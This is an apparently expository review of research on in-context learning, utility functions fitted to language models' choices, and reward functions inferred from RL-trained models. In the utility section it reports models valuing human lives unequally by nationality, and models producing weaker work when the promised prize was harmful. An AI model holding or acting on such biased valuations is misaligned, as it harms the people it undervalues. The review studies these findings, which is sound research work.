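With enough steps, the gradient-descent account can make exactly the same predictions as the Bayesian one. Suppose each target is w·x plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and the prior for w is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

−(1/2σ²)·Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² − w²/(2τ²)

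The most probable w minimises the squared error plus a penalty of (σ²/τ²)·w². This w is the ridge regression solution. The posterior is a bell curve, so its average is the same w. The Bayesian learner's average prediction therefore equals the converged regression's prediction for every set of examples.

For one-dimensional inputs, the shared solution is w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²/τ²). If both variances are 1, the two examples above give 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67. Gradient descent on the penalised loss, again with a step size of 0.2, approaches this value from below:

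| Procedure | Weight | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.40 | 4.20 |
| Three gradient steps | 1.56 | 4.68 |
| Gradient descent to convergence | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Bayesian posterior mean | 1.67 | 5.00 |

If a network predicts 5.00, its behaviour can't show which account is right, and more examples would not help because the two formulas agree on all of them. Other procedures also reach this answer. Mahankali and colleagues cite constructions in which transformers invert a matrix with Newton's method or update an exact solution one example at a time. The ridge-like behaviour of the transformers in Raventós and colleagues' study is consistent with any of these.

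A network that stops early is easier to classify, since one gradient step gives 3.00 and the posterior mean is 5.00. Mahankali and colleagues show that a single linear attention layer can't match the Bayesian answer, because ridge regression requires a matrix inverse that the layer can't compute. The two accounts are complementary in this case, because the Bayesian predictor is the target and a single gradient step is the layer's best approximation to it.

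Changing the prior also distinguishes the accounts. When there are only a few training tasks, the Bayesian predictor is one that has memorised them, and the networks of Raventós and colleagues resembled it in that case. Ridge regression on the examples in the prompt can't match this predictor because it has no access to the list of training tasks.

### Softmax attention and looser kinds of gradient descent

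Most of these results leave out the softmax that practical transformers use. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) includes it and studies classification instead of regression. The network is given labelled points on a sphere and must label a new one. The small model is now a sum of bell-shaped bumps, one around each example, and one gradient step, starting from zero, sets their heights. This is gradient descent with a kernel, which here measures how close two points are.

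One softmax attention layer can produce the same result, with a score for each class of

A · (sum of e^(xᵢ·x_q/σ²) over the examples in that class) / (the same sum over all examples)

where σ sets the width of the bumps and A scales the scores. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If A is 5 and the examples of two classes receive 90% and 10% of the attention, the scores are 4.5 and 0.5, and the first class gets a probability of 98%.

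Ordinary kernel gradient descent does not have this denominator. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret it as a step size that adapts to the context and shrinks when many examples lie near the new point. This fits the idea of training a small model only loosely, because the step size depends on the new point, so no single trained model could exist before that point arrives. The formula is also a vote in which nearby examples count for more, and the outputs fit both descriptions equally well.

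With A and σ chosen to minimise the classification loss, the formula had nearly the same loss as trained networks on tasks with five classes and 100 examples. It also gave the correct class nearly the same probability as the networks did on each prompt. Some networks learned a different strategy, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels. The experiments used a single attention layer with no feed-forward layer.

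In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to almost any transformer. They proved that adding examples to the input has exactly the same effect on a block's output as a certain change to its feed-forward weights. For example, suppose attention outputs 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the next layer multiplies by 4. The final output with the examples is 12, and changing the layer's weight from 4 to 6 would give the same output without them.

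As more examples arrive, the equivalent weight changes form a sequence, which they write as gradient descent. But they point out that one can write any sequence of weight changes this way by choosing a suitable loss. The change in the weight W from 4 to 6, for instance, is one step of size 1 on the loss −2W. The result holds even for untrained networks, so it can't by itself show that a network learns anything from its examples. The claim becomes testable only if the loss has some independent connection to the task.

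Dherin and colleagues show such a connection for linear regression. With suitable weights and linear attention, their loss reduces to the usual squared error. In a trained transformer, the equivalent weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from explicit training on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to more realistic blocks but leaves models trained on language for future work.

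### From regression to language models

In 2023, Dai and colleagues argued that a GPT-style model implicitly fine-tunes itself when it reads examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model's weights. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, note that this claim is much stronger than von Oswald's. A linear model has a simple gradient that one layer can calculate, whereas the gradient of a whole transformer is extremely complicated.

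They re-examined Dai's evidence, which compared how examples and fine-tuning change a model's internal vectors. The original measure rescaled the vectors before subtracting them, so two unrelated random changes could score 0.25. With a corrected measure, trained models averaged 0.09 over five datasets, and so did untrained models, which can't learn in context. On a corrected measure of attention patterns, trained models scored somewhat higher than untrained ones on average (0.22 against 0.15), although not on every dataset.

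Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural obstacle to equating in-context learning with gradient descent. When a model reads examples, each layer can use only the output of earlier layers, but in fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on later layers. They tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without information from later ones. Across six datasets, its average similarity to in-context learning was 0.17 on the corrected measure of internal vectors, compared with 0.10 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both values are low, and the team could not rule out that something else, such as larger updates, caused the improvement.

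Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, questioned whether the regression experiments show anything about language models. The networks in those experiments trained only on the kind of prompts used to test them, whereas language models train on ordinary text. They also argued that the constructed weights are unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 model with seven billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse. The sparsity objection is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald's construction constrains only certain products of the matrices, and many less sparse matrices have the same products.

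Their test of example order is more direct. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles labelled by topic, in ten orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably with the order, which rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent.

Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also process examples one at a time, as it did in Dai's experiments, in which case their order matters. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 5), two steps of size 0.2 starting from zero give a weight of 2.08 in that order and 2.00 in the reverse order. Shen's group had also tested such variants, and found LLaMA-7B much more sensitive to order than any of them.

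They then compared outputs on four language datasets. They either put one to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, adjusting all the weights or only one matrix in a single layer. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. It classified 42% of the news articles correctly with eight examples and 69% with 512. Prompting achieved about 69% with a few examples.

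These results are strong evidence against implicit fine-tuning but weaker evidence against a small internal model. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the regression theory proposes about one step per layer. The search for a small model covered only a few plausible places, because the whole network could not be searched. Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because versions of the model fine-tuned with different settings mostly overlapped little with each other.

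*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison in later models, though it did not directly test the gradient-descent account. The study used fine-tuning and in-context learning to teach artificial grammars to 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. It then measured whether the same strings were easy or hard to predict under both methods. The losses were positively correlated, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. If reading examples were equivalent to fine-tuning, the correlation should have stayed close to 1.

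Repetition also affected the methods differently. Fine-tuning usually needed several passes over the same strings, while repeating strings in the prompt made in-context learning worse. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the decline to the space the repeats take up. If in-context learning were a single averaged gradient step, repeating every example the same number of times would change nothing, because the average would stay the same.

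## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

Theorists can derive what a good learner would predict in tasks like regression, but not whether a language model will choose a kayak or a horse when offered both. Researchers instead ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. This function describes the model as if it had an objective, but all of its parameters are free, so the evidence for it has to come from behaviour that wasn't used in the fit.

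### From choices to numbers

A utility function can represent a chooser's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) calls preferences that meet both conditions coherent. Coherence fixes only the order of the utilities, so assigning 3, 2 and 1 to x, y and z describes the same preferences as assigning 100, 2 and 1.

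Language models don't always repeat a choice, and this variation carries extra information. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. Repeating the question with the options in both orders gives a probability for each choice. They then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

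P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a model chooses a bicycle over a kayak 69% of the time and a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time. The ranking is bicycle, kayak, parrot. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of two variances is 1, so the gaps in utility are 0.5 and 1.0. Setting the parrot's utility to 0 puts the kayak at 1.0 and the bicycle at 1.5. The fit then predicts that the model will choose the bicycle over the parrot 93% of the time, a probability that the ranking alone doesn't provide.

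The spacing also matters for gambles. If the model values a gamble at its average utility, a coin toss between the bicycle and the parrot is worth 0.75, less than the kayak. If the kayak were at 0.5, the ranking of the three items would be the same, but the coin toss would be worth more than the kayak.

If the language model actually chose the bicycle over the parrot only 75% of the time, the ranking would stay the same, but no utilities with equal variances would match all three percentages. Giving the bicycle a much larger variance than the others would match them exactly. Three outcomes are therefore too few to test the utility model properly. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs but only 1,000 means and variances, so the utility model may not fit the choices.

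Researchers usually test the fit by its held-out accuracy, which is how often the model chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility in pairs left out of the fit. In the example, the prediction for the bicycle and the parrot would count as correct whether the true figure was 93% or 75%. High held-out accuracy is therefore good evidence that the utilities rank the outcomes correctly, but weak evidence that the distances between them are right.

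### Coherence that grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Larger models were more decisive and less often preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest, such cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples. The fitted utility functions also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

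Other findings suggested that the utilities were more than a summary of the answers. The utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results in larger models than in smaller ones. Linear detectors could predict the utilities from the larger models' internal vectors, although that does not show that the models use this information to choose. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

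Mazeika and colleagues conclude from this evidence that language models have value systems and do not merely repeat opinions from their training data. The evidence that the models' choices are coherent is strong, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion about values. A model could learn from text which states of the world people describe as better, and give equally coherent answers, without those judgements affecting anything else it does. The painting test comes closest to ruling this out, but in it the model is still only answering a question about which option to pick.

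When two outcomes were close in utility, GPT-4o often answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, because averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. But a bias towards one letter that was only strong enough to override weak preferences would have the same effect.

Their most striking results are exchange rates between human lives. For each country, they fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utility of saving N people, then found the numbers of people from two countries that have equal utility. By this measure, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility for GPT-4o as one in Japan. If two curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the utility gap (the difference in b) divided by a. A tenfold rate then requires a gap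 of 2.3 if a is 1, but only 0.58 if a is 0.25. A modest gap can therefore produce a large exchange rate, and held-out accuracy does not test whether the size of the gap is right.

### Offering a model what it prefers

If fitted utilities are values in the ordinary sense, a model might work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted a separate utility function for each model on each of four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies.

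The 28 fits had a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest was 0.889. Some of the choices were easy to predict, because most outcomes include a number saved, and the language models almost always chose to save more members of the same group. But the policy fits, which involved no such numbers, still averaged 0.921.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a contest and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of entries whose prompts differed only in this outcome, which came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models judged which entry in each pair was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

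The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This result means little unless the models can produce better work and the judges can recognise it. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman repeated the contest with the same prize for both entries, a health programme at a children's hospital, and added an appeal for maximum effort to one of the prompts. The entries with the appeal won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling the model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" at the task also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

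Another control tested whether the sentence about the prize affected what the models wrote. When the prize was harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries from a contest with no prize, so it evidently did in this case.

Further checks gave no sign of an effect hidden by the design:

- A larger gap in utility between the two prizes did not reliably raise the win rate.
- Entries written for a preferred outcome won 48.6% of the time against the ordinary children's hospital entries. The appeal for effort had easily beaten those same entries, so there was room to improve.
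- Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

The judges called 54% of the pairs in the main experiment ties, which left an average of 138 decided pairs for each combination of model and task. With that sample size, a combination needed a win rate of roughly 63% to pass the test, so the test would have missed small effects in single combinations. The overall average is more precise and makes a general win rate above about 54% unlikely. For grant abstracts alone, however, the interval extends to 58.3%.

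The effort control is also limited, because asking the model for effort is a direct instruction, while a prize only gives it a reason to try harder. A model trained to do equally good work for every user might have stable preferences and still write the same essay for either prize. The experiment is strong evidence that these utilities do not work as general incentives, but it does not show that they have no influence on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman add that they did not test the latest frontier models and that other preferences might act differently. Their suggestion that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern therefore needs evidence beyond writing quality.

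Slama and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The two studies are compatible. Recommending a charity is a choice between outcomes, much like the questions used to fit the utilities, whereas writing a good translation is not. The weaker work for harmful prizes may be a milder form of refusal.

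### Whether one function fits every kind of question

Software that helps people choose flights or hotels sometimes uses a language model to estimate how much a user would pay for each option, based on the user's description of what they want. These estimates are of the user's utilities rather than the model's own, but the method again assumes that a single utility function can account for all the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking about the same options in two ways.

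Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $300 for flight A and $400 for flight B, and the tickets cost $220 and $360. The user would gain $80 from A and $40 from B, so B would have to become $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model, asked directly, answers that B need only become $10 cheaper, no utility function can reproduce all three answers. The closest one values the flights at $290 and $410 and differs from each of the model's answers by $10.

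Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each question 15 times to average out random variation, divided the questions into nine sets, and fitted the best utility function to each model's answers in each set. For five of the models, no single function could fit all the answers in any set, and for Qwen 3.6 27B, none could in four of the sets. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

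The direct comparison differed reliably from the one implied by the separate valuations in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but the two methods clearly favoured opposite options in only 2% to 13%. The order of the options was thus much more stable than the amounts. Ford and colleagues point out that people are also inconsistent when they state what they would pay, but the study did not include a human comparison.

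A different test, using choices between investments, led to a similar conclusion. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read utilities directly from the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. If the scores for "A" and "B" are s_A and s_B, the softmax function gives

P(A)/P(B) = e^((s_A − s_B)/τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists use the same formula for a chooser whose utilities are s_A and s_B plus random noise. The formula fits any scores whatever, just as Dherin and colleagues could write any sequence of weight changes as gradient descent, so the match is not evidence of preferences. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave as stable utilities should.

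The models ranked investments consistently and responded smoothly to changes in risk and return. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change its score. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. Under softmax with fixed scores, a model that chooses A twice as often as B must do so whatever else is on the list. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, which matters mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

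### Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

Most real decisions are made under uncertainty, and then a choice alone does not reveal a preference. A doctor who diagnoses an illness on thin evidence may think the illness likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate these explanations by asking a language model for the probability of illness and, in a separate prompt, for a decision. The model can diagnose illness, rule it out, or defer. If p is the stated probability, the expected losses are

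- diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: a fixed cost

For example, if the losses are 1 for a false diagnosis, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, the best decision is to rule out illness when its probability p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. The ratios between the losses are estimated from many such decisions.

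Yamin and colleagues applied this to GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnostic tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions. The costs that the models stated when asked accounted for only 24% to 60%. Part of this difference is expected, because only the fitted costs were chosen to match the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks. A low cost of deferring explains that behaviour, but the decisions then show little about how the model weighs false alarms against missed illnesses.

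Predicting the effect of a new prompt is a harder test of the method. If a prompt specifies the costs the model should use, one can calculate how much its decisions should improve, assuming its beliefs stay the same. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. Refitting the costs after the new prompt raised the correlation to 0.91, but that calculation uses the same decisions it is meant to explain.

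The predictions failed when the prompt supplied the correct probability of illness. The predicted improvements, which assumed that penalties would stay the same, correlated at −0.26 with the actual ones. With this prompt, the models also acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty. So although beliefs and preferences can be separated in theory, a prompt meant to change one can change both.

A fitted utility can also mistake poor planning for a preference. In a game where two players contribute to a common fund, a low contribution may come from selfishness or from failing to consider later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. (Inverse reinforcement learning likewise infers a reward function from an agent's actions.) Their utility function is

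U ∝ θ_m·[(1 − θ_a)·own payoff + θ_a·partner's payoff] − θ_eq·|difference in payoffs| + θ_env·environmental outcome

Five other parameters describe how the player departs from maximising this utility, for example by discounting future rounds, repeating its last move or sometimes choosing at random.

For example, suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to each player and only payoffs matter. The contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.6. A player with θ_a = 0 should keep the token, while one with θ_a = 0.5 gains 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 in utility and should contribute.

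Abels and colleagues fitted these weights to three language models' choices in three games and, separately, to the models' answers on 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five designed for the study. In the tests, the weights on a model's own payoff and its partner's were about equal for all three models. In the games, almost all of that combined weight was on the model's own payoff, and the weight on the environment was usually lower too. As a result, the utilities fitted to the tests underestimated the models' own payoffs in every game.

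Utilities fitted in one game retained some predictive value in the others. This is better evidence of a stable preference than high accuracy within a single test, though the transferred model also includes the five parameters for mistakes and habits, which may account for some of that predictive value. The fitted weights sometimes differed between games even when the instructions were clear. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third.

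### Comparing models and stages of training

Fitted utilities work best for questions similar to the choices they were fitted to. They can predict which of two new outcomes a model will pick when the question has the same format. They can also measure differences between models, or changes in one model, because the same flaws in the method tend to affect both sides of the comparison.

Two studies used fitted utilities to measure whether retraining had changed the choices it was meant to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to make the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new pairs of outcomes rose from 73% to 91%. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. The fitted utilities were less informative about other answers. On open-ended questions,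 the Llama model picked its highest-utility option only 37% of the time before retraining and 30% of the time afterwards.

A comparison is easier to interpret when the utility function has a few meaningful parts instead of a separate number for every outcome. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. A speaker has to comment on a friend's cake, which the speaker would give between one and five stars. The probability of each possible remark is proportional to

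exp( α·(ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre) )

U_inf is high if the remark conveys the speaker's true opinion, U_soc is high if it makes the friend feel good, and U_pre is high if it makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. For a one-star cake, "terrible" is informative and "amazing" is kind, while "not amazing" hints at the truth with some tact. People trying to be both informative and kind tended to choose indirect remarks like this.

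Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Prompting the models to be informative raised the weight on information more than it does in people. Without any such prompt, the fitted weight on appearing honest rather than kind was 0.23 higher for models with a small reasoning budget than for models with none, on a scale from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty).

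They also followed two smaller open models through eight runs, training each model on each of two sets of feedback data with each of two methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model affected the final weights more than the feedback data or the method did.

The fit also predicted held-out responses, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and a comparison with other theories of how the models choose their words would be more convincing. The three goals come from research on people, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be the best ones for describing language models. The fit will assign weights to honesty, kindness and appearance even if a model chooses its remarks for some other reason.

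## Reward functions inferred from models trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader gives each one a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a program, such as a set of tests for computer code, or a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Researchers can infer a reward function from the trained model's behaviour and compare it with the one used in training. A utility function fitted to a language model cannot be checked this way, because nobody gave the model an original to compare it with.

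### The best response to a reward with a penalty

A model trained only to raise its reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and training maximises

average reward − β × divergence of the new model from the original

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the coin example, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This objective has an exact optimum. If π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward, the best model is

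π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rearrange the objective for any model π into β·ln Z(x) − β × (divergence of π from π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives two responses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities, 0.35 and 0.65. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the second response would have a probability of more than 99.9%. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

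### Reading the formula backwards

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is called the implicit reward, and one can calculate it from the two models' probabilities. In the example, it is −0.41 for the first response and 0.59 for the second. The true rewards were 0 and 1, so the implicit rewards have the correct difference of 1, but both are too low by β·ln Z(x), which is 0.41.

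No amount of data on the model's responses would reveal the missing 0.41. If the rewards had been 10 and 11, both weights would have been e²⁰ times larger, and dividing by their sum would still have given 0.35 and 0.65. For the same reason, adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward doesn't change the model. An implicit reward can therefore be used to compare two responses to one prompt, but not to tell whether the grader gave higher rewards on one prompt than on another. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards can't be recovered either, since rewards of 0 and 2 with β = 1 lead to the same model.

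The recovered difference is correct only if training reached the optimum. Suppose training stopped when both responses had a probability of 0.5. The implicit rewards would then differ by 0.69 instead of 1, so unfinished training would look like a weaker reward.

The formula also fits any two language models that give every response some probability. There is always a reward for which the second model is the optimum when training starts from the first, even if the second never had any reinforcement learning. An implicit reward is therefore a testable explanation only when it is used to predict something new, such as which of two unfamiliar responses people would prefer.

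### Why implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the implicit reward as a training method, direct preference optimisation. Each training example has a prompt, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels. The same loss can also train an ordinary, explicit reward model, which computes a score by applying a single linear layer to the language model's internal vector for the whole response.

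Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked why implicit reward models usually rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, although both can use the same starting model, data and loss. One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it can raise the reward of a correct answer only by becoming more likely to write it. They proved that the required increase can be tiny. For a difference in reward of 1 with β = 0.5, the probability of writing a correct answer needs to grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so an answer that started at one in a billion would still be very unlikely.

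An experiment confirmed this using the task of recognising Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Implicit reward models distinguished correct from incorrect trips on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit reward models, but the implicit models never generated a correct trip.

Razin and colleagues found a better explanation in how a training step on one response changes the reward of another. For an explicit reward model with fixed internal vectors, the change depends on how similar the two responses' vectors are. These vectors tend to reflect meaning, so raising the reward of "I agree" usually also raises the reward of "That's my view too". An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making "agree" more likely at some point in a sentence makes other words less likely there, including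 its synonyms.

To test this, the researchers trained both versions to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked these responses perfectly. On reworded responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement whenever the wording was new.

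The effect was smaller with realistic data. The table gives the average accuracy for six language models with between one and eight billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
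| Mathematics | A set with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Sensitivity to wording explains the second and fifth rows well. It does not explain why implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues expect that other factors are involved.

These results complicate using the implicit reward to explain a trained model. The implicit reward reproduces how the model's probabilities changed, because it is defined by that change. But it can rank reworded responses in the opposite order from the preferences used in training, so it may be a poor guide to the objective the developers intended.

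### Inferring a reward from behaviour alone

Calculating an implicit reward requires the probabilities of both the original and the trained model. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell formally introduced in 2000, starts only from an agent's behavior. It looks for a reward function that would explain the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens.

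This inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's actions depend on its reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse three common assumptions:

- an optimal agent always takes an action with the highest expected total reward
- a Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions exponentially more often, but sometimes takes worse ones
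- an agent of the "maximal causal entropy" type trades off reward against keeping its choices as varied as possible

The penalised optimum above is closely related to the last of these, with staying near the original model taking the place of variety.

Under each assumption, different rewards can produce identical behaviour. An optimal agent chooses tea over coffee whether tea is worth one point more or a hundred. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices reveal more about its reward if we know how noisy they are. It would choose tea 73% of the time for a difference of one point and almost always for a difference of a hundred.

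The timing of rewards creates another ambiguity. Suppose one grader gives a language model 1 point for a finished answer, while another gives 3 points after a polite opening, subtracts them at the end, and then gives the same 1 point. If rewards count equally whenever they arrive, every complete answer earns the same total from both graders, so no behaviour can distinguish them. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the totals would still match on entirely different prompts.

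When outcomes are random, different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. For example, suppose a button produces outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for X and 10 for Y average 5, as do rewards of 5 for each, so an agent that cares about expected reward would press the button equally often in both cases. If someone then rewires the button so that it always produces X, pressing it gives a reward of 0 under the first reward function and 5 under the second, and we can't tell from the agent's earlier behaviour which one applies. Observing the same agent in several environments can reduce this ambiguity, a 2021 result that Skalse and Abate credit to Cao and colleagues.

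### When the behavioural model is wrong

A mistaken assumption about how the agent decides can make a false reward function look correct. For example, most methods assume that agents discount the future exponentially, by the same factor for each day of delay. Psychologists have found that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with the first days of delay mattering most.

Suppose someone values a prize at its points divided by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. They would choose 10 points now over 15 tomorrow, because 15/2 is only 7.5, but 15 points in eleven days over 10 in ten days, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. No daily discount factor can produce both choices, so an observer who assumes exponential discounting would have to explain the switch by a difference in reward, perhaps concluding that this person especially likes receiving things today.

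In an extreme case, the inferred reward can have the wrong sign, because an agent that always picks the best action for some reward behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for the negative of that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that infers both the reward and the agent's way of deciding from the same data, preferring the simplest combination, will always face some degenerate solutions. These fit the behaviour but are useless as accounts of the agent's reward.

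In practice, no behavioural model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate derive exactly how an agent can depart from each of the three standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

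Reward functions are in one respect easier to infer from the behaviour of language models than from that of people, because developers know the training rule and researchers can use it as the behavioural model. Researchers still have to assume that training came close to the optimum.

### Recovering a reward for avoiding toxic language

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could recover a reward function they already knew. They used reinforcement learning to train two small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward from the trained models' outputs.

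They treated non-toxic text from the trained model as examples of expert behaviour and toxic text from the untrained model as examples of poor behaviour. The reconstructed reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal vector for the text. They adjusted the weights to score the expert examples above the poor ones, with an extra penalty whenever a toxic text scored higher.

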